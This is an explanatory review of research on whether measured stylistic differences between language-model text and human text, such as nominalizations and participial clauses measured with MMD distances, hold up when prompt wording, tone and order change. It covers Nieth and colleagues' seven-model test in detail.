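# Whether measured differences between model and human text survive changes in prompt wording, tone and ordering

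## What is compared, and where the prompt comes in

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing and then produces text. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, linguists and computer scientists have published dozens of studies comparing text from these models (model text) with text that people wrote or spoke (human text). Most report a stylistic difference, meaning that certain words or grammatical constructions are more common in one than in the other, whatever the topic. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveys 44 of these studies. The most common findings are that model text has a smaller vocabulary, more repetition and an impersonal style heavy in nouns.

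Teachers would like to use such differences to spot machine-written homework, and developers could use them to judge how naturally a model writes. Both uses depend on the difference coming from the model itself. But a model writes in response to a prompt, the written input that tells it what to produce, and most researchers use one prompt for a whole study. The gap they measure may come from the model, the wording of that prompt, or the two together. They can find out by rewriting the prompt and measuring again. A result has prompt stability to the degree that it stays the same when the wording changes.

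### How a comparison works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model writes news the way journalists do. She collects a few hundred human articles, asks the model to write an article to match each one, and uses a program to count linguistic features in both collections. Because longer texts usually contain more instances of a feature, she converts the counts to rates per 1,000 words, so 8 instances in a 400-word article become a rate of 20. Then she compares the rates.

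Many researchers take their features from a list that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. The 67 Biber features are grammatical and lexical patterns that software can find, including tense, pronouns, passives, average word length and small classes of words such as downtoners ("barely", "slightly"). *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) uses them and gives rates per 1,000 tokens, counting punctuation marks as well as words.

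The features include nominalizations, present participial clauses and contractions. A nominalization is a noun formed from a verb or an adjective, such as "development" or "robustness", and packs a lot of information into few words. A present participial clause is built around an "-ing" verb. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) quotes a sentence from OpenAI's GPT-4o that has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." Contractions are shortened forms such as "don't" or "it's", and tend to appear alongside "I", "you" and present-tense verbs, in language where people interact directly.

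Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, marked up some of these features in four openings to the same story, about a Jeep that has ended up in a rooftop office. The human writer used no nominalizations and two attributive adjectives (adjectives placed before a noun), while Google's Gemma 12B used two nominalizations and ten such adjectives. All three model versions contained present participial clauses, and the human version had none. One story proves very little, so researchers work with hundreds of texts.

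A rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what kind of text it comes from. Linguists use the word register for the variety of language used in a particular situation, such as conversation, news or academic writing. Contractions are common in conversation and rare in research papers, so a model that uses few of them could sound natural in a research paper but stilted in conversation. A fair comparison therefore sets model news against human news and model conversation against human conversation. Researchers can tell the model which register they want only through the prompt, so the prompt is bound to affect the style. The question is how much of that effect comes from the register requested and how much from the wording of the request.

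In the final comparison, researchers can compare features one at a time or all at once. For example, Reinhart and colleagues report that GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. Nieth and colleagues instead use all the features to compute a single distance between two collections of texts, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and judge it against a human baseline, the distance between two samples of human text.

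### The parts of a prompt

The prompt in a study usually contains more than the question a chatbot user would type. The researcher writes a prompt template, a fixed wording with slots for the details of each text. A template has several parts, and the one Nieth and colleagues use for news articles, which they publish in full, contains all the common ones.

| Part of the prompt | What it does | In the news template of Nieth and colleagues |
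|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions before the request | Casts the model as a writer for a British newspaper and lets it add names and facts |
| User request | Asks for the text | Asks for an article that fits a summary |
| Details of the text wanted | Fill the slots and change from text to text | A one-sentence summary of a real BBC article |
| Minimum length | Keeps texts long enough to measure | At least 400 words |
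| Example texts | Show the model human texts of the same kind | None in the basic version, up to three in others |
| Opening words | Start the model's answer, which it then has to carry on | "Certainly, here is my answer:" |

Each part of the prompt could plausibly shift the style. A model told to act as a newspaper writer may write more formally than one that is only asked for an article. A minimum length may lead to padding when the summary contains little information. The details supplied also vary a great deal between registers. For a conversation, Nieth and colleagues supply the place, the topics, the relationship between the speakers, and their ages, dialects, education and other characteristics, whereas for a story they supply only the idea that a forum user posted. Their conversation template also puts the same "Certainly, here is my answer:" in front of what should be casual talk.

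The prompt's wording sometimes shows up in the results. Reinhart and colleagues list the words that each model overuses most, and for two instruction-following versions of Meta's Llama 3 one of those words is "continuation", at 29 and 52 times the human rate. This is probably because the researchers had asked for a continuation, and the models sometimes introduced their output with that word. The artefact is easy to spot because the word looks odd in the list, but a prompt's effect on the rate of nominalizations would be harder to notice.

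### Describing a situation or supplying text to continue

Prompts also differ in the information they give the model. Some, like the news template above, describe a situation and leave the model to work out what language suits it. Nieth and colleagues call this implicit-register conditioning. They use the same term for prompts with example texts, because the examples come from other situations and the model still has to apply what they show to a new one.

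Other prompts give the model part of a human text and ask it to continue. Reinhart and colleagues took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each human text, gave the model the first chunk, asked it to continue in the same style, and compared the result with the second chunk. *Differentiate ChatGPT-generated and Human-written Medical Texts* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar method for medical abstracts and radiology reports. Its prompt shows ChatGPT one complete example, split into a beginning and an end, then gives the beginning of a new text and asks for the rest at a stated length. Liao, Liu and colleagues preferred this to other kinds of prompt because continuation "can produce more human-like text". That is a reasonable motive, but it implies that the choice of prompt affects the measured difference between model and human text.

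Nieth and colleagues object to continuation because the human chunk already contains the patterns of the register, so the model only has to continue them. The objection seems fair if the aim is to test whether a model can write as people do in a given situation without an example, but it has less force if the aim is to test whether the model can maintain a style it has been shown. Continuation and description studies answer different questions, so there is no reason to expect the gaps they measure to match.

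The choice also limits which models a researcher can test. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat products, has been trained further to follow instructions. Base models tend not to follow requests, so Nieth and colleagues, who used only requests as prompts, left them out. Reinhart and colleagues used continuation prompts, so they could test both kinds of Llama 3. They found that the base versions were closer to human rates than the instruction-tuned ones.

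### What a single prompt leaves open

Suppose a researcher finds 20 nominalizations per 1,000 words in human news articles. She prompts a model to write matching articles and finds 30 per 1,000 words. She reports that the model uses nominalizations 50% more often than journalists do, which is correct for the articles she compared.

Suppose a colleague rewrites the prompt in a more relaxed tone and puts the instructions in a different order, but still asks for the same articles, from the same summaries and at the same length. This time he counts 22, so the gap has shrunk from 10 to 2. Most of what looked like a habit of the model came from the first prompt. If he had counted 29 or 31 instead, the original claim would look much safer.

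The first researcher cannot tell which of these situations she is in without testing at least one more wording of the prompt. Collecting more articles from the same template or showing that the difference is statistically significant will not help, because even ten thousand texts from one template give a very precise figure for that template and no information about any other.

### How rarely anyone checked

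Terčon and Dobrovoljc surveyed 44 studies and found that 9 used more than one prompt, 32 used a single prompt, and 3 did not state what prompt they used. The choice of models was also narrow. According to the survey's table, 18 studies used only GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, and 25 used some other model, alone or alongside GPT-3.5. The survey gives the share that used another model as about 43%, but that is the share that did not list GPT-3.5.

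According to Terčon and Dobrovoljc, none of the nine studies that used several prompts set out to compare the language that different prompts produced. Some of the nine had other reasons for using more than one.

Some studies changed the task given to the model. Mitrović, Andreoletti and Ayoub (2023), in *ChatGPT or Human?*, used short online reviews. In one experiment ChatGPT wrote reviews from the researchers' own queries, and in another it rephrased reviews written by people. Their detector had more trouble with the rephrased reviews. Mindner, Schlippe and Schaaff (2023), in *Classification of Human- and AI-Generated Texts*, asked ChatGPT either to generate a text on a topic or to rephrase a Wikipedia passage, with and without the added phrase "in a way a human would do it". They collected 100 texts from each of these four prompts and trained separate detectors for each set. The table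 gives the best F1 score, a measure of detection that reaches 100 when the detector makes no mistakes, and average sentence lengths calculated from the paper's word and sentence totals.

| Text | Best detection score (F1) | Words per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Human (Wikipedia) | – | 22.1 |
| Generate, plain | 98.0 | 19.4 |
| Generate, "in a way a human would do it" | 96.9 | 19.5 |
| Rephrase, plain | 78.9 | 21.7 |
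| Rephrase, "in a way a human would do it" | 81.7 | 19.8 |

The big drop in detection between generating and rephrasing is not surprising, since a rephrased passage keeps much of what the human author wrote. The added phrase made no real difference to sentence length when ChatGPT wrote from scratch, but when ChatGPT rephrased, it shortened the sentences by almost two words and took them further from the human average. This is one small experiment with one model, and the phrase does more than reword the prompt, because it asks for something new about the output. Still, the experiment shows a gap in sentence length that is nearly absent under one prompt and clear under another.

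To choose a prompt for *ArguGPT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote 20 versions of the instructions that accompany an essay question, read the resulting essays, kept 5 versions and ran those on six essay questions. An automatic marking system then scored the essays for quality. The average scores were close, between about 19.7 and 21, and they used the highest-scoring version to generate the corpus. One of the lower-scoring versions had asked for "a large vocabulary and a wide range of sentence structures", which is roughly what they later measured when they compared model essays with human ones. They report only quality scores for the five versions, and two essays can earn the same score in quite different styles. Choosing a prompt by its scores may also have biased the comparison towards whatever the marking system scores highly.

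Liao and colleagues came closest to testing whether the prompt matters. For the journal version of their medical study, *Differentiating ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Medical Texts* (2023), they used two prompts and ran each one twice, which gave them 8,800 ChatGPT texts and 2,200 human ones for each type of document. They pooled all 8,800 for the linguistic analysis and averaged the detection results over the four batches. Their best detector was right about radiology reports 95.6% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points between batches, roughly ten times the spread for medical abstracts. Because the results are averaged, readers can't tell whether the prompts or chance caused that spread.

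One result changed direction between the two versions of the study. In the preprint, which used a single prompt for each type of document, ChatGPT's radiology reports had longer sentences than the human ones (10.4 words against 9.7). In the journal version, which added a second prompt, they had slightly shorter ones (10.2 against 10.4). The human figure also changed, so something other than the prompt must have changed too. Without separate figures for each prompt, it is impossible to say how much the second one contributed.

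## How the order, tone and formality of a prompt are varied

Most of what is known about rewording prompts comes from research on how accurately models answer questions. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites Lu and colleagues (2022) as finding that the order of the worked examples in a prompt often mattered more than their number. According to *The Brittle Compass* (Harvan, Šuppa and colleagues, 2025), He and colleagues (2024) found that a new template could shift the performance of smaller models by up to 40%. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) called for evaluating models with many prompts instead of one. Researchers studying style can build their prompt variants in the same way, but the accuracy results apply less well to style, because a model can give the same correct answer formally or casually.

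### Building a set of variants

A prompt variant asks for the same text in different words. Here is a short writing prompt with five variants.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | Write a news article based on the summary below. The article should be at least 400 words long. |
| Reordered | In at least 400 words, write a news article based on the summary below. |
| Curt | News article from the summary below. At least 400 words. |
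| Polite | Please could you write a news article based on the summary below? The article should be at least 400 words long. Thank you. |
| Formal | Compose a news article on the basis of the summary provided below. The article must comprise no fewer than 400 words. |
| Colloquial | Hey, can you knock out a news article from the summary below? Needs to be 400 words or more. |

Now suppose the researcher adds "Use professional vocabulary." This is a constraint of the kind Koike and colleagues study, and it asks for a different article. If nominalizations increase, the model may simply have followed the instruction. The increase is therefore little evidence of whether the original finding depended on how the researcher phrased the request.

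Researchers don't always separate the two. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists a "formatting tweak" among its minor variations, but the tweak bans titles and colons, which would directly change any count of punctuation. Some of Xie and colleagues' variants add words such as "roughly" or "if applicable", which loosen the original requirements. Even the colloquial version above is doubtful, because "knock out" may suggest that a quick job will do.

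Two papers address part of this problem by separating changes of structure from changes of tone. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) lists neutral changes, including reordering clauses, swapping in safe synonyms and turning a statement into a question. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) uses a similar list and adds a separate set of rewrites in styles such as formal, casual, polite and confident. If a result changes only under the stylistic rewrites, a researcher can suspect that tone is the cause. Nieth and colleagues vary order, tone and phrasing across four extra templates.

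### One change at a time, or several

A researcher can attribute a shift in the output to one property of the prompt if she changes only that property. Changing several at once requires fewer prompts, but she can then conclude only that something in the wording mattered.

*AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to describe a creature from another planet, includes a rewording that only drops the instruction to imagine the creature and asks directly for a description. Another rewording replaces the verb, the word for the creature and the phrase for the planet together, so a change in the answers could come from any of the three. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) rewrites the role description, the layout of the personal details and the task instructions all at once. Across three wordings, the score of one model, DeepSeek V3.2, moved by 1.3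 percentage points on one set of tasks and 13.3 on another. Wording clearly can affect the score there, but these figures don't show which component caused the change.

For five properties with two settings each, changing everything together takes 2 templates, changing one property at a time takes 6, and covering every combination takes 32. Unlike the other two, the full set shows whether a property matters only in combination with others, for example if politeness affects the output only when the prompt is informal.

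However, tone is hard to change alone. In the table above, the polite version is a 23-word question and the curt version is a 10-word fragment, so comparing them also compares prompts of different length and grammatical form.

### Who writes the variants, and does the meaning survive?

Researchers can write variants by hand, which gives them control but limits how many they can produce. *AlienBench* has five, while Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, rewrote 15 questions in nine styles, for 135 prompts. Xie and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, which would be impractical by hand.

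Prompt variants written by a model have a style of their own. *Out of Style* (2025) asks a model to make search queries informal and instructs it not to keep repeating a phrase such as "hey, so like". A "casual" set written this way may test one model's idea of casual English more than the way people type.

Rewriting a prompt can also change what it asks for, so researchers check for this. Van Koevering and Field (2026) made the most careful check here in *It's How You Ask*, where they had GPT-4 rewrite real requests for workplace documents. Three people compared 60 of the rewrites with the originals, not counting a fourth who had misunderstood the instructions, and the majority judged that 57 still set the same task. Raters also scored the rewrites somewhat lower for realism than real prompts (3.84 against 4.37 out of 5).

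Sotic and Kamps instead used GPT-4.1 to judge how well each style kept the meaning of the question. Its average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, ranged from 4.28 for technical jargon to 5.00 for an aggressive tone. This method is quick, but GPT-4.1 was also the model being tested, and it may miss the same shifts in meaning when judging as when answering.

### Separating wording from chance

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt produces a different text each time. Two prompts will therefore give slightly different rates of nominalizations even if their wording has no effect. A researcher has to run each prompt repeatedly to find out how much of the difference is due to chance.

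Suppose the rate varies between articles with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8 per 1,000 words. The average over *n* articles then has a standard deviation of 8/√*n*, which is about 2.5 for 10 articles and 0.6 for 200. A gap of 3 between two templates could therefore easily be chance with 10 articles from each, but almost certainly isn't with 200.

*ReJump* (2025) expresses the comparison as a ratio:

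prompt sensitivity = spread across prompt variants ÷ spread across repeated runs of one prompt

A value near 1 means that rewording the prompt changes the result about as much as running the same prompt again. *ReJump* uses only three variants and three runs, so each spread is a rough estimate. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses ten runs of a standard prompt to measure chance, and 30 variants (three tones, each with ten wordings) to measure the effect of the prompt. It sets the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero for the variants.

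Haase and colleagues ran the largest version of this design. They gave 12 models 10 prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle, and collected 100 answers for every pairing of model and prompt. They then treated each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + chance

The table shows how much of the variation came from each source. The interaction is the variation that arises only from a particular pairing of model and prompt. For the number of ideas, the interaction figure is what remains after subtracting the other three figures.

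| Source of variation | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Chance | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Only four of the ten prompts made minor changes, while others gave the model a creative persona, an example or advice on having better ideas, so the 36.4% does not estimate the effect of rewording. Prompts about originality unsurprisingly affected originality. They hardly affected the number of ideas, which Haase and colleagues attribute to the prompts not addressing it. Prompts might also have little effect on grammatical features they don't mention, but this experiment did not measure any.

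### Effects on task performance

The best-known tests of prompt order, tone and wording measure how well a model does its task. They do not measure stylistic differences or compare the model's output with human text.

In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) varied word order in a deliberately simple task. They asked seven instruction-tuned models whether an item belonged to a small set, such as whether "apple" was in a set of four fruits. Some templates named the set first ("Does the set … contain …?") and others named the item first. They combined this choice with every option for the nouns, verbs, quotation marks and list format, which gave 480 templates for the simplest type of question, and ran more than 60 million queries in all. The models always chose the most likely next word, so random sampling did not affect the answers.

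Accuracy was high, from 94.7% for the smallest model to 99.9% for the best. Whether the set or the element came first was one of the few features with a consistent effect, though the better order differed between models. The order of items within the set also mattered. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered whether "East" was in a list of hearts, clubs and spades, but got it wrong when spades came before clubs. A finding that reordering a prompt makes no difference for one model therefore may not hold for another.

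To test tone, Sotic and Kamps gave GPT-4.1 their 135 prompts. The questions asked for opinions, such as whether honesty matters more than politeness, so answers couldn't be marked right or wrong. Instead, GPT-4.1 rated how close each answer was in meaning to its answer to the original question.

| Style of the prompt | Question keeps its meaning (0–5) | Answer keeps its meaning (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
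| Aggressive | 5.00 | 3.39 |
| Conversational | 4.83 | 3.39 |
| Polite | 4.89 | 3.50 |
| Technical jargon | 4.28 | 3.11 |
| New formatting only | 4.89 | 3.44 |

The answers changed much more than the questions did. But a change of formatting had about the same effect as a change of tone, and Sotic and Kamps don't report a second answer to the unchanged question. That answer might also have scored around 3.5, in which case the change of tone made no difference.

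They also read the answers to one question closely. The aggressive prompt produced a ranking of values without reasons, the polite one a lot of preamble and no single ranking, and the jargon-filled one formal language. With only one answer per prompt style, these differences are suggestive at most.

Studies suggest that the effect of tone on accuracy depends on the model. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) tested four models and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was least accurate with neutral prompts, while the smaller Flash Lite was most accurate with polite and other moderate prompts. Tone can also change how much a model writes, although the direction is unclear. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o wrote least when the prompt was rude, whereas *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) associates polite prompts with answers about 14 tokens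 shorter. Length matters because some measures of style depend on it, such as the share of different words in a text, which falls as the text gets longer and words repeat.

For wording, Xie and colleagues had the model Qwen-plus answer all 132,000 prompts, meaning the 12,000 originals and their variants. A third model, Grok-4-fast, scored the answers for quality from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had steadier scores across their 11 wordings. The fitted line was

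average score = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

and it accounted for 70% of the variation. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but part of the pattern may have a simpler cause: scores near the top of a scale have less room to vary. 

Each prompt got only one answer, so the variation across wordings includes the variation that would occur by chance if the same prompt were repeated. Every variant differed from the original prompt in at least two ways, and there is no separate result for tone.

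Xie and colleagues then tried to make results more consistent by adding technical terms and explicit directions to the prompts, such as a request for bullet points. In creative writing, this cut the standard deviation of the quality scores from 9.13 to 4.28, but the average score also fell from 78.85 to 72.55. These additions constrain the output, so a researcher who uses them to get more stable scores is no longer testing the original request.

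### Do models take on the style of the prompt?

Linguists call it accommodation when people adjust their language to whoever they are talking to, and convergence when the adjustment makes the speakers more alike. If models converge on the style of their prompts, a formal template will produce more formal text, and part of any measured stylistic difference will come from how the researcher wrote the prompt.

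Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, gave 16 Llama and Gemma models the first five turns of a human dialogue and had each model write one speaker's turns from then on. They compared each model reply with the human's original reply and with a random line from another conversation. They scored how closely a reply matched the turn before it in length and in function words (such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions) as 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the values for the two turns. A 15-word reply to a 10-word turn scores 1 − 5/25, or 0.8.

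The models matched the previous turn's function words better than random lines did in 44 of 48 combinations of model and dialogue collection. In 79% of combinations, they also reused more of the previous turn's words than the human had. Instruction-tuned models generally converged less with the previous turn than base models did, partly because the context did not remove some of their habits. Only 39% of the human replies had any conjunctions, but in 47% of turns the largest instruction-tuned Gemma model added conjunctions that the human reply lacked.

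*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) also found convergence in logs of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It measures convergence as the probability that a reply contains a type of word when the previous message did, minus the overall probability that a reply contains it. In English, the average for function words was 0.068 for ChatGPT and 0.035 for its users, so ChatGPT was about 7 percentage points more likely than usual to use a type of function word just after the user had. For common nouns, the figures were 0.442 and 0.141. ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages.

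The noun figure is weak evidence about style, because an answer about dogs has to mention dogs. The function-word figure is better evidence, but the measure records only whether a type of word is present. Longer messages contain more types of word, so if long questions get long answers, some of this convergence reflects matching length.

Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, set up 17 versions of GPT-4o with different ways of speaking and had them talk in pairs on the same topic, without telling them to adapt to each other. They then checked whether the grammatical patterns in the second half of a conversation had appeared in the partner's first half more often than in an unrelated conversation. The effect was 0.198 for GPT-4o and 0.228 for human telephone calls, or odds about 22% and 26% higher.

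Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, reanalysed the everyday dialogues that Blevins and colleagues had generated, using 1,901 replies per model. All eight instruction-tuned models shared more grammatical patterns with the previous turn than the human replies did, with odds 1.5 to 2.2 times as high. But the models' replies also contained more structure, which increases overlap with almost any text. Once Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, the excess over humans shrank in all four Llama models, was no longer detectable in three of the four Gemma models, and grew in the smallest Gemma model. Much of what looks like adaptation to the prompt may be a general tendency to write fuller sentences.

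These findings all concern replies in a conversation. When someone requests an article or a letter, the text is meant for another reader, so there is less reason for it to match the requester's style. Van Koevering and Field's experiment is closer to that situation. They took 427 real requests (200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters) and made two versions of each. One had hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", words such as "we" and "our", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other was direct and had none of these. They were studying gender, since earlier research associates the first style with women's writing and the second with men's, but the design also tests the effect of tone.

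Across four models, the direct prompts tended to produce longer words and harder-to-read text. They also produced more formal text for all three kinds of document. The politeness of the output did not change, even though the softer prompts contained 7 to 60 times as much polite language. A researcher who tested only "please" and "thank you" might therefore conclude that tone has no effect and miss the change in formality. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an older test that seems to conflict with this result, in which polite prompts made DistilGPT2's language 14.1% more sophisticated. DistilGPT2 is a very small model from 2019, so the newer result deserves more weight.

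Van Koevering and Field argue that the models are not just mirroring the prompt. In GPT-4's responses, the prompt's score on a stylistic measure never explained more than about 8% of the variation in the response's score. That rules out close copying, but the figure would also be low if the effect on the responses were small to begin with, and the main comparison of complexity gives only the direction and significance of each difference, not its size. Their example suggests another explanation. The direct prompt, "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team", produced an email. The softer one began "Let's compose an email together", and the model said it would be happy to help before offering a draft. If such openings stay in the measured text, they make it less formal even when the email itself is the same.

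The formality score Van Koevering and Field use rises with the share of nouns and similar words and falls with the share of verbs and similar words. One of the most common findings about model text is that it is heavy in nouns. Researchers tend to write direct prompts like "Write a news article", and some of the reported excess of nouns could come from that directness. Van Koevering and Field did not compare the responses with emails written by people, so we can't tell from their experiment how much.

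## A full test with seven models and five prompt templates

Van Koevering and Field varied the tone of their prompts but had no human emails to compare the results with. Nieth and colleagues (May 2026) measured how far seven models' writing differed from human texts in five registers, then rewrote one of their prompts four times and measured again. Their study is the clearest direct test of whether a measured stylistic difference depends on the wording of the prompt.

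### The texts and the models

Each register has its own collection of human texts.

| Register | Human texts | Details supplied to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Transcripts of informal British conversations, from the Spoken BNC2014 corpus | Setting, topics and facts about the speakers |
| Academic writing | Introductions to papers from a computational linguistics conference, 2009–2018 | Title and abstract |
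| Instructions | Articles from the how-to website wikiHow | Title and headline |
| Stories | Posts in a Reddit forum for creative writing | Another user's story idea |
| News | BBC articles | One-sentence summary |

All five collections predate ChatGPT, so the human side should contain almost no model text.

Nieth and colleagues used samples of 600 texts. To choose the human texts for a register, they first dropped the few with the longest details, such as unusually long story ideas from the Reddit forum. They then drew 1,000 random sets from the rest and kept the one that best matched the full collection. On average, a feature's rate in the chosen set differed from its rate in the full collection by less than 0.06 standard deviations, so the sets represent their collections well.

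The published transcripts of the conversations leave out names, places and other personal details, and these gaps would distort a count of nouns. Nieth and colleagues filled them with invented details, using common English names that matched each speaker's gender.

The test used seven instruction-tuned models that anyone can download: Apertus 70B, from a group of Swiss universities; Meta's Llama 8B and 70B; Google's Gemma 12B and 27B; and Alibaba's Qwen 8B and 32B. The numbers give each model's size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

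For each register, every model received the details of the 600 human texts and wrote one text per human text, with a minimum length of 400 words. A model's news articles therefore cover the same events as the BBC's. The seven models wrote 21,000 texts across the five registers before any change to the prompts. The temperature was 1, so the models picked each word with exactly the probability they had calculated for it. Nieth and colleagues switched off Qwen's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

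They then counted the 67 Biber features in every text and standardised the rates by subtracting the human average for the register and dividing by the human standard deviation. If human articles average 20 nominalizations per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 8, an article with 28 gets a value of 1. Without this step, very common features such as nouns would outweigh rare ones. Each text becomes a list of 67 numbers, or a point in 67-dimensional space, and each sample is a cloud of 600 points.

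### Turning 67 features into one distance

To compare two clouds, Nieth and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed it as a way to decide whether two samples come from different distributions. They define it through a search among smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between the samples. In practice nobody has to carry out the search, because the squared MMD can be calculated from pairs of texts:

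MMD² = average *k*(human, human) + average *k*(model, model) − 2 × average *k*(human, model)

Here *k* is the similarity of two texts, which runs from 1 for texts with identical features down towards 0 for texts that are very far apart:

*k* = exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²)

The distance *d* is the straight-line distance between the two points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on all 67 features. The bandwidth *σ* sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows.

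The first term in the formula for MMD² is therefore the average similarity of human texts to each other, and the second is the same for model texts. The third is the average similarity between a human text and a model text, which is subtracted twice to balance the other two. If the model writes just as people do, a human text is as similar to a model text as to another human text, and the terms cancel out. If the two sets of texts differ, the third term is smaller and the result is positive.

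As an example with one feature, suppose two human articles have 20 and 28 nominalizations per 1,000 words and two model articles have 28 and 36. With the average of 20 and standard deviation of 8 used above, the standardised values are 0 and 1 for the human articles and 1 and 2 for the model articles. If *σ* is 1, articles with the same value have a similarity of 1, articles one unit apart have exp(−0.5) = 0.607, and articles two units apart have exp(−2) = 0.135. Each comparison involves four pairs, because an article also forms a pair with itself.

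| Comparison | Similarities of the four pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 1, 0.607, 0.607, 1 | 0.803 |
| Model with model | 1, 0.607, 0.607, 1 | 0.803 |
| Human with model | 0.607, 0.135, 1, 0.607 | 0.587 |

So MMD² = 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587 = 0.432.

MMD² detects differences in spread as well as in averages. Suppose the model articles have 12 and 36 nominalizations instead. Their average is 24, the same as for the two human articles, so comparing average rates would show no difference. But their standardised values are −1 and 2. The model articles are much less similar to each other (0.506 on average) and also less similar to the human ones (0.371), and MMD² is 0.567.

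It also picks up differences in how features combine. A model could use contractions, "I" and "you" as often as people do but put the contractions in different texts than people would. Nieth and colleagues point out that, with the kind of similarity used here, the MMD between two underlying distributions is zero only if they are identical in every such respect.

The choice of bandwidth matters more with 67 features than with one. Each standardised feature has a variance of 1 among human texts, so the squared distance between two random human texts averages 2 × 67 = 134, a distance of about 11.6. With a bandwidth of 1, the similarity of such a pair would be exp(−67), practically zero, and every text would look completely unlike every other. Nieth and colleagues avoid this with the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth from the median distance between pairs of texts. (In the small example,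 the six distances between the four original articles are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, so the median is 1.) A typical pair then has a similarity of about 0.6, so other pairs can score noticeably higher or lower. The rule is a common convention, and *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) cites many studies that use it. Nieth and colleagues fix one bandwidth for each register, so the distances of different models in that register are on the same scale.

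### The human baseline

To interpret a squared MMD of 0.05, we need to know how far apart two samples of human text usually are. Even two samples of BBC articles differ somewhat in their features, because they cover different events and have different authors. Nieth and colleagues therefore repeatedly split the human texts in a register into two samples and calculated the distance between them, which gave a range for the distance that arises by chance. The upper limit of this range was about 0.0025 in every register, and a model's distance from human text would have to be below that for its output to pass for another sample of human text on these features.

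The baseline depends on how many texts are in each sample. When Nieth and colleagues increased the sample size from 50 to 400, the average distance between human samples fell sharply, and after that it levelled off. The formula explains most of this. When a text forms a pair with itself, the similarity is always 1, which slightly raises the first two terms but never the third. For two samples of *n* texts from the same source, the extra amount averages

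2 × (1 − typical similarity) / *n*

With a typical similarity of 0.6, that is 0.016 for 50 texts and 0.0013 for 600. Distances from studies with different sample sizes therefore can't be compared directly. A model tested on 50 texts could have a distance several times the baseline of 0.0025 even if it wrote just as people do.

Nieth and colleagues chose a sample size of 600 as a compromise between accuracy and computing time. The Spoken BNC2014 also limited the sample size, since it has only about 1,200 conversations, just enough for two samples of 600.

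### Results in the five registers

No model came within the human baseline in any register, but the size of the gap varied a lot. In conversation, the distances were generally many times the baseline, far more than in wikiHow articles.

Nieth and colleagues also checked the gap by training a simple classifier to tell human texts from model texts using a weighted sum of the 67 features. They used equal numbers of both, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

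| Register | Closest to people | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Qwen models | 98.8% |
| News | Qwen models | 95.4% |
| Academic writing | Apertus 70B | 95.1% |
| Stories | Qwen models | 92.3% |
| Instructions | Apertus 70B | 92.0% |

A single classifier trained on all the registers was right only 88.1% of the time. The features that distinguish model text from human text evidently differ in part between conversation and research papers.

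A model's size did not determine how close its text came to human text. Qwen 8B, one of the two smallest models, did well in nearly every register. Model family mattered more than size. When Nieth and colleagues measured the distances between models, those from the same family tended to be close together even when their sizes were very different, and the Gemma models were far from the rest. All seven models received the same prompts, so prompt wording alone cannot explain the differences between them, though the models may have reacted to it differently.

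The paper also suggests that instruction tuning plays a role. Apertus, tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to human text than Llama 3.3 70B, tuned on more than 10 million, in every register except conversation. This is thin evidence, because the models differ in many other ways, including their training data. Reinhart and colleagues made a more direct comparison between base and instruction-tuned versions of the same Llama models.

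The overall distance does not show which features are responsible, so Nieth and colleagues also compared the features' average rates. Several differences appeared in almost every register.

| Feature | Models compared with people | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | Longer | None |
| Present participial clauses | More | Qwen models in stories |
| Nominalizations | More | Qwen models in stories |
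| Attributive adjectives | More | Qwen models in stories |
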